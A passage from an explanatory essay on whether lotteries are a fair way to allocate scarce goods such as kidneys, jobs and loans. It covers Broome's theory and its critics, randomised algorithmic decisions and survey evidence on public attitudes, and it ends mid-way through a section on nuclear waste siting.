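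A kidney, unlike £100, can't be usefully divided. The hospital can give it to Ann, give it to Ben or let it go to waste, and only wasting it treats the two equally. That would be fair but terrible, so the hospital should use the kidney and make the unavoidable unfairness as small as it can. Broome argues that a lottery reduces the unfairness because an equal chance of the kidney gives each patient "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Tossing a coin gives Ann and Ben the same chance, but only one of them gets the kidney, so it is fairer than choosing Ann outright and less fair than wasting the kidney.

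Broome thinks people should draw lots between equal claims only when the good is valuable enough to make up for the unequal result. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* describes two children who can't agree on a Sunday outing, and each would rather stay at home than see the other win a coin toss. On Broome's theory, their preference has some basis in fairness, even if most parents would toss the coin and go out anyway.

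The theory also leaves open what the patients have a claim to. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to a kidney than a 70-year-old. If they have a claim to treatment when they are ill, age makes no difference. The hospital must settle that question before it can know whether an even draw would be fair.

### Keeping out bad reasons

Stone values lotteries for a simpler reason, which is that they keep bias out of a decision. A doctor who chooses freely between two equal patients might be swayed, perhaps without noticing, by a patient's looks, accent or family connections. A lottery prevents this because no reason of any kind affects who wins. Stone calls this the *sanitizing effect*. But a lottery also shuts out good reasons. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's test is that a lottery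 is appropriate when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

In *What Makes a Lottery Fair?* (1980), George Sher reserves lotteries for claims that are exactly equal. He prefers them to an arbitrary choice because hidden favouritism can always influence such a choice. He holds that a lottery can be fair even if physics has already fixed who will win, as long as the outcomes are equally likely on the available evidence.

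In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) emphasizes *indeterminacy*, which has three forms. Two candidates may be exactly tied, as when they receive the same number of votes. They may be equally good as far as anyone knows, and finding out more may not be worthwhile. Or there may be no reliable way to compare them, as when a hospital has to rank a teenager's need against a middle-aged man's, or a general's past contribution to society against a factory worker's. Elster says one might as well draw lots in all three cases.

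Elster recognises that "might as well" is weaker than "must". If nothing relevant separates the candidates, the hospital could treat the tallest or the shortest first. His objections to doing so are mostly practical. Tall people already tend to earn more, so a rule in their favour would add to an existing advantage. If a rule depends on something people can change, they will waste effort or even harm themselves trying to qualify. Men have injured themselves to avoid military service, and they have less reason to do so if a lottery decides who serves. Avoiding such incentives can justify a lottery even when there is a clear best candidate.

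Elster finds the argument from fairness less convincing. He thinks fairness usually means only that like cases should be treated alike, which is sensible but adds little. In a stronger version of the argument, every life is equally valuable, so everyone should have an equal chance whatever the differences between them. Elster rejects this because it would give a kidney patient who is sure to die within weeks the same chance as one who could live for decades.

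Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, replies that Elster's arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives all depend on the sanitizing effect, which is a lottery's ability to keep bad reasons out of a decision. This seems right about incentives, since a coin doesn't respond to reasons and so nobody can bribe or impress it. It is less obviously right about fairness, if Broome has described fairness correctly. If everyone knows that a doctor is perfectly impartial, there are no bad reasons to keep out, so for Stone the lottery loses most of its point. But if this doctor simply picks Ann, Ben's equal claim has received nothing, not even a chance. As Piller explains, Broome thinks that even an expert who understood fairness would draw lots, because the lottery isn't meant to make up for the expert's ignorance or bias.

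### Does the draw have to be random?

People have often settled disputes with events that were unpredictable but not random in any deep sense. Elster takes an example from Thomas Gataker, who wrote a treatise on lots in 1619. Two travellers who disagree about which road to take choose by the direction in which the next bird flies. The bird's direction has a cause, but for Elster it matters only that neither traveller can predict or control it, so the two results are equally likely as far as they know.

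Such *natural lotteries* are easy to rig. Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, and Darius had arranged for his horse to meet a mare there beforehand. Elster suggests that one person propose the event and the other decide what each result means, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. He also suggests using an event that has already happened, so that nobody can interfere with it.

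With these precautions, Elster's travellers also have everything that Sher and Stone ask for, but Broome wants more. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager describe a procedure that gives the good to whichever patient has the larger pancreas. Neither patient knows in advance whose is larger, and neither can change it. Yet the loser could protest, in Broome's phrase, that winning was "never on the cards". The same patient would also lose to the same rival every time the hospital used this rule, whereas each coin toss would give them a new chance.

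One could answer that a coin toss is just as fixed, since the coin's starting position and speed determine how it lands. If so, nobody ever has a real chance, and Broome's complaint applies to every lottery. His defenders can reply that a chance is real enough if no one could predict the result even with the best instruments. A high, spinning toss meets that standard, but a comparison of two pancreases doesn't, because a scan would reveal their sizes in minutes.

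Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, also sees a reason to prefer a deliberately arranged draw to a natural one, because it gives each person an equal chance in place of the equal claim that can't be met. A more practical reason is that any fixed trait may be correlated with something that should not count. If large people tend to have a large pancreas, the pancreas rule favours large people, and this may go unnoticed until the hospital has used the rule many times. So even someone who rejects Broome's view of chance should usually choose the coin.

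### Should a weaker claim ever win?

If two claims are nearly equal, an even draw ignores the difference and choosing the stronger one ignores the weaker. Broome proposes a *weighted lottery*, in which people with stronger claims have higher chances. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, give a simple formula for it:

chance of winning = strength of the person's claim / sum of all the claims.

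Suppose three people have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to one good, and a lottery gives each person a chance in proportion to their claim. The claims add up to 2, so the chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. Everyone could win, and a stronger claim always means a better chance, but the person with the strongest claim still has a 55% chance of losing.

If there are two goods, a second draw applies the same formula to the two people left after the first. The three people's chances of getting a good are then about 79%, 65% and 56%. Strict proportion would require 90%, 60% and 50%, so repeated draws give the weaker claimants a better chance than their claims warrant. Broome did not mean "proportion" very precisely, and the gap may not trouble him.

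His main argument for weighting is based on near-ties. If two people are equally hungry, each should have a 50% chance of getting the only meal. If one of them is very slightly less hungry, it is hard to believe that this person's fair chance drops from 50% to nothing.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries. In his example, you need a medicine to save your life, and I need it to save my little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery gives me about a one in a thousand chance of getting the medicine. Hooker thinks it would be wrong to take even that risk with your life, and that there is nothing unfair about giving you the medicine without a lottery.

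Piller thinks Broome can agree. The finger example mixes fairness with the size of the benefit, so Piller replaces it with two workers who have finished a shared task, one of whom may now go home early. If one did nine hours of the work and the other did one, a weighted lottery gives the second worker a 10% chance of leaving early. As a procedure, the lottery treats their claims proportionately, but it also creates a risk that the second worker wins, which would be a very unfair result.

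Some illustrative numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the unfairness of passing over a claim equals its strength. With claims of 0.51 and 0.49, drawing lots instead of choosing the stronger claim adds an expected unfairness in the result of 0.49 × (0.51 − 0.49), or about 0.01. Choosing the stronger claim removes a 0.49 chance that the weaker claimant should have had. With claims of 0.90 and 0.10, the lottery adds 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.08, and choosing the stronger claim removes a chance of only 0.10. The case for the lottery is therefore overwhelming in the first example but marginal in the second, where anyone who thinks an unfair result is somewhat worse than an unfair procedure will choose the stronger claim and let the person who worked nine hours go home.

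Broome's theory gives no way to weigh the two kinds of unfairness against each other, so Piller has to judge this himself. He concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are similar in strength, and notes that Broome himself recommends lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal". This view is plausible, but more modest than the slogan about proportion suggests. Hooker faces a harder problem, because if the stronger claim should always win, then a worker who worked a minute longer than a colleague should go home every time, and lotteries would be for exact ties only.

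Elster raised a different worry after Broome put the proposal to him in discussion. Ten kidneys are available for ten old patients, who would each live five more years with one, and ten young patients, who would each live twenty. If need is measured by years gained, each old patient gets one chance in five and each young patient four in five. Most of the kidneys might then go to the old by bad luck. This is unlikely with ten kidneys. If the hospital held ten separate draws, each between one old and one young patient, the old patients would win six or more kidneys only about 0.6% of the time. With two kidneys and two such draws, both would go to old patients 4% of the time. The hospital can avoid the problem by reserving two of the ten kidneys for the old patients and eight for the young, and drawing lots within each group.

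| Method | Old patients treated | Young patients treated | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those with the greatest need | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Reserve kidneys in proportion to claims | 2 | 8 | 170 |
| Even draw among all twenty (average) | 5 | 5 | 125 |

Elster still objects, tentatively, that two young patients will die so that two old ones can live a quarter as long as the young ones would have. He expects the young patients to find this monstrous. By Piller's standard they might be right, because claims to 20 years and 5 years aren't close. But the example assumes an answer to the earlier question about what people have a claim to. If the patients have a claim to treatment rather than to years of life, all twenty claims are equal and the method in the last row is the fair one.

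### Is a chance worth anything to the loser?

Kornhauser and Sager describe a lottery as a way of dividing the indivisible. If there are G units of a good and P people, everyone receives a G/P chance of one unit. But a patient who loses the draw for a kidney dies, as does one whom the hospital never considered. Stone and the philosopher Tim Henning reply that a chance of a kidney is not a portion of a kidney. A physical division leaves nothing over, but after the chances are divided there is still a whole kidney, and one person gets all of it.

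Piller accepts this criticism but says it doesn't apply to Broome, who never claimed that a lottery distributes the good equally. On his reading, tossing a coin partly satisfies the demand for *fairness* because it treats equal claims in the same way, but it doesn't partly satisfy anyone's *claim*. This reading is coherent and fits Broome's insistence that only withholding the good would be perfectly fair. It fits less well with what Broome wrote in 1990, that a lottery meets the requirement of fairness only if giving someone a chance counts as a surrogate satisfaction of their claim. That is close to what Stone and Henning take him to mean.

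On Piller's reading, a chance isn't worth anything in itself, so Broome needs another reason why equal chances matter. The natural one is that giving people equal chances is a way of treating them as equals, which brings Broome closer to Stone. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, Stone (2009) counts fairness of treatment among the conditions of a just allocation, and holds that it depends on the intentions of the person allocating the good rather than on who finally gets it.

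Zollman warns that someone who strictly prefers tossing a coin to either option will be dissatisfied with any result and want to toss again. The hospital thought a toss was better than giving Ann the kidney, so if the coin picks Ann, the hospital seems to have reason to toss again. Broome's theory has a good answer, because it counts how the hospital treated the two claims as part of the outcome. Giving Ann the kidney after a fair toss, when Ben has already had his chance, is a different act from giving it to her without one.

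It is less clear what to do if a third patient, Cal, arrives before the operation with an equally strong claim. The philosopher Gerard Vong argues that Broome's account is unfair in cases like this, which unfold over time, and Le Blevennec responds to him in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (2023). If the hospital gives Cal a one-in-three chance of displacing the earlier winner, Ann and Ben each end up with the same chance (1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3). The hospital does not have to start again, but Ann may lose a kidney she had been told was hers.

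### Can anyone measure a claim?

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood (2015) argue that nobody could work out the right weights for a lottery, which would require knowing, for example, how much stronger a claim to save an arm is than a claim to save a finger. A lottery with the wrong weights would be unfair by Broome's standard. They add that Broome distrusts the experts and rules that might help set the weights, so his theory defeats itself.

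Sharadin (2016) replies in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that any account of fairness needs some way to value claims, so this is not a special problem for Broome. Jain and colleagues say the same about utilitarian and rights-based ways of allocating resources. Even a hospital that treats the neediest patient has to compare patients' needs.

A weighted lottery is less sensitive to small errors than a rule that gives the good to the patient with the stronger claim. Suppose a hospital rates two patients' claims at 0.61 and 0.60 when the true figures are the other way round. Under a weighted lottery, the mistake changes each patient's chance by less than one percentage point. Under the other rule, it cuts the chance of the patient with the stronger claim from 100% to zero. A weighted lottery does comparable damage only when the weights are badly wrong.

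Some claims may have no exact strength, however much anyone knows about them. Piller would give the person with the threatened arm a chance between about 75% and 98%, and suggests that one could draw a number at random from such a range and use it as the weight. But if every number in the range is equally likely, this is equivalent to a single lottery with a chance of 86.5%, the midpoint. The method therefore still produces a precise answer, which won't much reassure someone who denies that there is one. Piller seems to be right to reject the charge that the theory defeats itself, because Broome's worry that experts may be biased doesn't commit him to saying that they can't judge how badly someone needs a kidney.

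### Does drawing lots evade the decision?

Elster argues that it can be reasonable to stop looking for reasons and toss a coin, even for doctors, judges and employers, who have a duty to decide well and may seem to be neglecting it. Sometimes there is no right decision, or finding it isn't worthwhile. In a custody dispute between two fit parents, for example, a court can keep gathering evidence until it finds some small difference between them, but the child may suffer more from the long dispute than it gains from the slightly better home.

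Elster argues that rejected job applicants have no right to a more careful assessment. They have a right to equal concern and respect, and a lottery among those who pass a reasonable threshold doesn't violate it. But he limits this argument mostly to choices that aim at some benefit to society, such as hiring workers or admitting law students. When people are competing because they need something, a difference large enough to detect will usually be large enough to justify the effort of detecting it.

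He also rejects adding chance to a process that already works. If a teacher knew which essays deserved an A and gave a random tenth of them a B, those students would rightly demand their proper grades. Piller gives the harsher example of a lecturer who marks every essay by throwing dice. On Broome's theory, the lecturer isn't being unfair to any of the students, because they all get the same treatment. They still have a serious complaint, since each had a claim to a proper reading and none got one. Piller calls this an injustice rather than an unfairness. So even when a lottery can share out an opportunity fairly, the person in charge still has to assess people first.

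### Should the greater number come first?

Most people think that a rescuer who can save either five people or one should save the five. John Taurek argued in 1977 that the rescuer should toss a coin, to give all six an equal chance. Broome's theory also appears to support a coin toss, because the one person has as strong a claim to rescue as any of the five.

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, agrees that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure in this case, but says the rescuer should save the five anyway, because fairness is one good among others and the greater good of saving five people overrides it here. The coin would save three people on average (half of one plus half of five). A lottery that gave the five a 5/6 chance would save about 4.3, and going straight to the five would save all five.

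This reply keeps the theory from giving an awful answer, but it makes the theory less definite. If fairness doesn't justify losing two lives, it might still justify losing one, or losing the 30 years of life that the proportional method sacrificed in Elster's example. Broome leaves this to judgement in each case. The question doesn't arise between Ann and Ben, because tossing the coin sacrifices no lives or years of life.

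## Does the case for lotteries apply to algorithmic predictions?

Philosophers usually defend lotteries with cases like a kidney that two patients need. When two models disagree about a scan, there may be no competing patient. Two main arguments support randomising algorithmic decisions as well. One, from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, is motivated by concern about many organisations using the same model. The other, from Jain and colleagues, including Creel, starts from Broome's theory that people with claims to a scarce good should get chances in proportion to those claims.

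### One refusal or five

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary decision wrongs no one. Suppose a manager interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces. A rejected applicant can call this unreasonable, but employers have no general duty to hire in the applicant's interest. The complaint must then be that the rule is bad for the employer, and it's hard to see why employers would owe it to applicants to run their businesses well. They allow exceptions. An employer who advertises one set of criteria and uses another may break a promise, and one who rejects people for their race wrongs them, though not because the decision is arbitrary.

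On this view, a lender does nothing wrong by picking one of several equally accurate models, since it serves the lender's aims as well as any of the others would. The problem comes when every lender picks the same one, because an applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects can't then get credit by trying another. Being shut out of work or credit altogether is a serious harm, and Creel and Hellman think it needs a justification even if the model is good. According to Jain and colleagues, over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software vendor, HireVue. Having more vendors might not help much if they all train their models on the same data.

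Creel and Hellman propose that firms draw a model at random from the good ones for each decision. Suppose half of the good models would approve an applicant. Five firms that share a model will all reject the applicant if that model does, but if each firm draws its own, the chance of five rejections is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. Such applicants get two and a half approvals on average either way, but with a shared model, half of them get five and the rest get none.

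| Share of good models that approve the applicant | Chance of five rejections if the firms share one randomly drawn model | Chance of five rejections if each firm draws separately |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Separate draws don't help an applicant whom every model rejects. The firms don't need a new draw for every applicant, because the figures are the same if each firm draws one model and keeps it. It would not help if a vendor drew one model and sold it to all five firms.

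### Do separate draws create more openings?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed if the number of jobs is fixed. When firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the first takes the top candidate and the next takes the runner-up. With three candidates and two jobs, one candidate misses out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, neither hires B. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again.

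This is a strong objection to using the 1/32 figure for jobs, because the figure assumes that one firm's decision doesn't affect another's. The objection is weaker for interviews, since one person can take up five while others get none, and for credit, where lenders can often make another loan.

But extra loans also lead to more defaults. Suppose the models are evenly split on 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay. One shared model approves about 500 of them, while separate draws at five lenders give about 969 at least one offer. If everyone with an offer takes one loan, there are 469 more borrowers, about 234 of whom default. So the more lenders people apply to, the closer the random rule gets to the default-good rule. Lenders who noticed this would probably raise their standards.

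Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates a chance. Even if it does, they argue, not every kind of randomness is suitable. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one comes closer to those chances than a coin toss does.

### Drawing lots in proportion to claims

Jain and colleagues avoid that last problem by weighting the lottery. They turn Broome's theory into two conditions. A stronger claim must bring a better chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. Picking the highest scores fails both, since everyone below the cut-off has the same chance of zero. A lottery with equal chances meets only the second. Their *iterative weighted selection*, the repeated draw described in the previous section, meets both.

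The *systemic exclusion rate* is the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. If five employers all interview the same 250 of 1,000 applicants, the rate is 75%. If each employer independently draws 250 names at random, the expected rate falls to 0.75⁵, or about 24%. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that such exclusion isn't always unfair, since someone who hasn't passed the bar exam can justifiably be refused every job as a lawyer.

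A full lottery sometimes passes over very strong candidates for weak ones, so Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery. With 250 places for 1,000 people, the top 125 get places outright and the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125. In a simulation where most people had middling claims, the partial lottery lowered the expected share of places going to suitable people by about 2%. It also cut the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers.

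In practice nobody knows the exact strength of a claim, so the researchers also used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland. The task was to give job-search help to those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, as 44% of the people in the records did. For one version of the lottery, the researchers trained 11 models, each on a random half of the training records. People got a place if all 11 models ranked them high enough. If only some models did, they entered a lottery for the remaining places, weighted by the share of models that ranked them high enough. This is a version of the random rule, since only people with ambiguous predictions enter the draw.

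The table shows the percentage of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for a year. The last column is for a lottery among people near the cut-off of a single model, with the same number of places and entrants.

| Type of model and share of people who get a place | Places filled by lot | Highest scores | Lottery where models disagree | Lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
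| Logistic regression, 25% | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest, 25% | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree, 25% | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |
| Decision tree, 10% | 97.4% | 69.5% | 64.6% | 68.3% |

With random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 250 places for 1,000 people, about 170 places go to people on whom all the models agree. The other 80 are assigned by lottery among 150 people. The lottery makes about one fewer correct choice per 500 places. The result for single decision trees, in the last row, is much worse. These trees varied so much with their training data that the models agreed on almost nobody, and the lottery lost nearly five percentage points.

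Jain and colleagues measured these results against what actually happened to people, and every lottery in the table did worse than picking the highest scores. This counts against their suggestion that the apparent loss of accuracy may be illusory because the predictions are so uncertain. Lotteries lose less accuracy when predictions are weaker, and the losses here are mostly small because the models weren't very good. The models' picks were right about 63% of the time, compared with 44% for names picked at random from everyone, so swapping people with similar scores doesn't reduce accuracy much.

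### Many equally good selections

If there are more qualified people than places, many different selections are equally good. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, point out that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. A selection that includes some unqualified people can also have many equals. If *k* places go to *q* qualified and *k* − *q* unqualified people, the number of equally good selections is

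(ways to choose *q* of the qualified people) × (ways to choose *k* − *q* of the unqualified people).

With six qualified and four unqualified people, there are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to fill five places with four qualified people and one unqualified person.

Equally accurate models produce only a small part of the variety among equally good selections. The researchers simulated a hospital programme with 250 places for 1,000 patients, of whom about 320 would qualify by having at least two chronic illnesses the next year. Two good models gave the same patient the same result 95% to 99% of the time, depending on how the researchers varied the models, but two selections drawn from all the equally good ones would agree only 80% of the time. Between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients didn't get a place from any of the models, so choosing a model at random would not have given them a chance.

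A lottery can't produce all this variety either, because the hospital learns which selections were equally good only after it sees who falls ill. The researchers tried giving three-quarters of the places to the highest-scoring patients and drawing lots for the rest among those with the next-highest scores. About 87% of the places went to qualified patients, nearly the same as without the lottery. But two draws agreed 94% of the time, only slightly less often than the most varied set of models did. With 500 places, agreement fell to 89%, and the lottery reduced accuracy by up to two percentage points. To reach patients whom every model badly underrates, the hospital would need a much wider lottery or better information about them.

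### Is there anything to share out?

Broome's argument applies only when a good is scarce and people's claims to it can be compared. A seat upgrade fits well. So does choosing whom to move off an overfull flight, although that choice distributes a burden instead of a good.

Tumour detection is different because whether one patient has a tumour doesn't depend on anyone else's scan. If the hospital can afford to test every patient with a doubtful scan, it can satisfy all their claims equally. Tossing a coin for each of them would treat equal claims unequally for no reason, so Broome's theory counts against it. The same applies to detecting fake reviews, since a website has room for every genuine one, and to detecting tax fraud. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice for this reason. They think randomising the outcome would be unfair because a court has to judge each defendant separately.

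The same task may or may not involve rationing, depending on supply. If the hospital has too few appointments for everyone with a doubtful scan, it has to share them out, and a lottery may be fair. A lender that can lend to everyone likely to repay only has to work out who they are. If it has money for only 400 loans and has 500 equally good applicants, it also has to choose which of them get one.

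Meyer and colleagues say that the public's dislike of the random rule contradicts the philosophical view that lotteries are a fair way to allocate scarce resources. That may be true for the airline tasks. But this view doesn't support letting chance decide who gets tested for cancer, so participants who objected to that weren't contradicting it.

### What chance can still do

Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't depend on scarcity. If every hospital uses the same model, a patient whose tumour it misses may get the same wrong answer from a second hospital. But a hospital can help this patient without using chance, by running two different models and ordering a test if either finds something suspicious. Ganesh and colleagues say that deliberate variety is desirable where identical outcomes are a bigger concern than arbitrary individual decisions. Even then, by the earlier comparison of harms,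 one of the two defaults will do at least as well as a coin flip.

Deciding at random can also help an organisation learn. A lender that never approves a certain kind of applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to learn may be the most compelling objection to sharing one algorithm. They simulated people repeatedly choosing between two options, always taking the one that had done better so far. People were more likely to end up wrong about which option was better when everyone shared the same information than when separate groups learned independently. Approving a few doubtful applicants at random would give a lender useful evidence and give those applicants loans they would otherwise be refused. Withholding cancer tests at random to learn about a model would be an experiment on patients, and much harder to defend.

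Unpredictability is useful when people try to get around the rules. If a tax office always audits the same kinds of return, people who cheat can learn to file a different kind. Random audits make that harder. This is a reason to choose at random whom to investigate, but it doesn't support deciding guilt that way.

### Three ways to randomise

A lender could "choose randomly" in at least three ways. It could toss a coin between approving and rejecting an applicant, draw one of the good models for each applicant, or hold a lottery among applicants with nearly equal scores.

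| Design | Chance of approval if 70 of 78 models approve | Fills an exact number of places? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between outcomes | 50% | No |
| Random model for each case | 90% | No |
| Lottery among near-equal scores | Depends on the scores and on who else enters | Yes |

A coin toss gives applicants the same chance however many models favour them, so it makes sense only when the models are about evenly split. It also doesn't work well when the number of places is fixed, because the number of winners varies.

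Picking a model at random for each case gives a person a better chance the more models favour them. Creel and Hellman like that every successful applicant has been picked by some model for a reason, which isn't true of a coin toss. But the share of models that favour someone isn't the same as the strength of their claim, and near-copies of one model can distort that share, just as they can distort a vote among models.

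A lottery among people with near-equal scores suits scarce goods best. It fills the right number of places, and the organisation can explain to the losers that their scores were too close to the winners' for the difference to matter. But if the lottery uses only one model's scores, it leaves out people about whom that model is confident but other models disagree. In the Swiss experiment, the lottery based on disagreement between models avoided this problem by including everyone whom some but not all of the models selected.

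### Checking the draw

A loser may suspect that someone rigged the draw. An organisation can make rigging very hard by fixing everything except the random number in advance. It closes entries, numbers the applicants and publishes a *cryptographic hash* of the list, including any weights. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the list, but doesn't reveal it. The organisation also publishes the formula it will use and names a future event it can't control, such as next Saturday's national lottery. After that lottery, it puts the winning numbers and each applicant's number into the formula, and the applicants with the lowest results get the places. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the organisation can't redraw until it likes the result.

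This proves only that the draw was honest. If the scores that decided who entered were biased, the check would not find the bias.

Firms that want separate draws must also make sure the draws are independent. If five firms put the same lottery numbers and the same national ID number into the same formula, an applicant who loses at one firm loses at all five. Adding each firm's name to the formula fixes this. But a shared draw can be better when people have preferences among the places. Hedden and Raghavan cite research on school admissions showing that more pupils get one of their top choices when all schools use the same random ranking than when each school makes its own.

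It is safer to have ordinary software make a random choice and give an AI agent the result than to ask the agent to choose at random. In October 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari reported tests of six models from three developers in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. In one task, agents had to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. One model came close to the right rate, but its choices followed a predictable pattern in the requests' ID numbers. The others picked hardly any. In a separate group task, agents that received the same ID number tended to make the same choice, and telling them to choose independently only partly solved the problem. When the researchers supplied a random number with each customer request, the agents followed it almost every time.

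## How do people judge lotteries in other settings?

Participants in the survey by Meyer and colleagues may have disliked chance partly because few of the eight tasks involved anything scarce. Other researchers have asked about vaccines, ventilators and sites for nuclear waste, where someone has to lose out, and most people still disliked lotteries. But the dislike varies a lot between countries, and many of the surveys compared lotteries with a procedure that would use relevant information about the people concerned.

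### Vaccines for half the nurses

The largest study, *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021, early in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. Participants read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and only 500 doses. Half read that the clinic would put all the names in a container, shuffle them and draw 500. The other half read that an independent committee of expert doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and select the 500 who would benefit most. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the method was appropriate.

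Mean agreement was 37.25 for the lottery and 61.19 for the committee, a gap of about 24 points (95% interval 21 to 27). Agreement was higher for the committee in every country.

| Country | Lottery | Expert committee | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 62.3 | 69.8 | 7.4 |
| China | 60.5 | 69.5 | 9.0 |
| United States | 49.6 | 63.6 | 14.0 |
| Australia | 43.8 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
| Canada | 40.5 | 62.2 | 21.7 |
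| Brazil | 34.7 | 59.2 | 24.6 |
| United Kingdom | 34.5 | 65.8 | 31.4 |
| Italy | 33.9 | 61.3 | 27.5 |
| Russia | 32.3 | 57.0 | 24.6 |
| Uganda | 29.2 | 58.7 | 29.6 |
| Spain | 28.9 | 61.1 | 32.2 |
| Colombia | 28.9 | 58.5 | 29.6 |
| France | 22.2 | 54.0 | 31.7 |
| Chile | 21.1 | 51.3 | 30.2 |

Ratings of the lottery differ by up to 41 points between countries, while ratings of the committee differ by less than 19. The most common rating of the lottery was 0 in most countries but 100 in India. The gap between the lottery and committee ratings was not statistically significant in India, China or Uganda after correction for multiple tests, though in Uganda this is only because the estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 6 to 53). The Indian and Ugandan samples also came mainly from cities, so they may not represent the rest of those countries.

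Political views mattered almost as much as the method. People on the right rated the lottery 50.0 on average, and people on the left rated it 28.2, even though philosophers usually defend lotteries on egalitarian grounds. Men liked the lottery more than women did (41.6 against 35.0), but Meyer and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction. The effect of income is unclear because Thomas and colleagues write that people with higher incomes were more favourable, while their table shows the reverse (36.1 for high incomes and 42.7 for low ones).

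Each participant read about only one method, so the lottery's low score doesn't come from participants comparing it with a more attractive option. This makes the result stronger than the side-by-side choices in the survey by Meyer and colleagues. The wording may even have raised the lottery's score slightly, because the researchers asked how much people agreed that the lottery was appropriate, but asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the committee was appropriate.

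Still, the study doesn't show that people dislike using chance to break ties. A thousand nurses would differ in age and health, and the committee was going to use those differences to choose the people who would benefit most. Participants who think doses should go where they do most good therefore had a reason to prefer the committee. The committee also had no connection with the clinic and knew none of the nurses, so Stone's main argument for lotteries, that they prevent favouritism, didn't apply. Thomas and colleagues accept that their description may have made the doctors seem able to identify exactly who would benefit. They think the gap might have been smaller if participants had known how difficult that is.

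They based their design on earlier experiments with Dutch students that come closer to a real tie. In the scenario, two patients would die without treatment, and the hospital had only one bed. Most students said that the two were equally deserving, and 36% thought a coin flip was fair. But only 17% chose to flip the coin, and the rest picked a patient themselves.

### One ventilator and two patients

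Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked people to make triage decisions and to rate the rules for making them. The 1,998 participants, from North America and Europe, imagined advising a hospital with one ventilator and two patients who would almost certainly die without it. The patients' descriptions varied at random in eight ways, including age, chance of survival and whether they had children. Each participant judged ten pairs, and for the last five could choose a lottery with equal chances instead of selecting a patient.

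Participants used the lottery in 20.3% of those pairs, and 61.6% of them used it at least once. Those who used it did so for between one and two pairs out of five, on average. Yet participants rated random selection the least fair of eight general rules, with a score of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Giving priority to the patients most likely to survive scored highest, at 5.0, and "first come, first served" scored 3.3.

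These results are less contradictory than they look. The rule that people rated would allocate ventilators by lottery regardless of any differences between patients. Someone with a 20% chance of survival would have the same chance of getting the ventilator as someone with an 80% chance. Drawing lots between those two patients would save 0.5 lives on average, compared with 0.8 if the likelier survivor were treated. People can consistently reject that rule as a general policy and still want a lottery when two patients seem evenly matched. However, participants didn't often face exact ties, because the patient descriptions could differ in many ways. Analyzing which pairs they left to chance would show whether they were using the lottery as a tie-breaker.

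Experts who favour medical lotteries usually want them only for close cases. According to Thomas and colleagues, a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses during the pandemic. The US National Academy's report on vaccines put high-risk health workers and other vulnerable groups first, and allowed random selection within a group if there were too few doses for everyone in it.

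In surveys without this restriction, people repeatedly rank lotteries at or near the bottom. In *Preferences for scarce medical resource allocation* (Grover and colleagues, 2020), 515 people ranked eight principles. Saving the most lives and treating the sickest first ranked highest, while lotteries and "reciprocity" (rewarding past contributions) ranked lowest. Thomas and colleagues cite surveys in Korea and Portugal with similar results for lotteries.

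But an average can hide a sizeable minority. Awad and colleagues found that opinion on how to allocate ventilators was polarised in every country they studied, a result Thomas and colleagues also describe. One large group wanted doctors to use all the available medical criteria, and another large group wanted them to use none and to allocate ventilators by lottery or order of arrival.

### Where to put nuclear waste

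People don't seem to like lotteries any better for allocating burdens. By 1993, Switzerland had narrowed the possible sites for a low- and mid-level radioactive waste repository to four communities. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions*, asked residents to rate seven ways of choosing a site, and stressed that every method would be limited to technically feasible sites.

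| Way of choosing the site | Share who found it acceptable |
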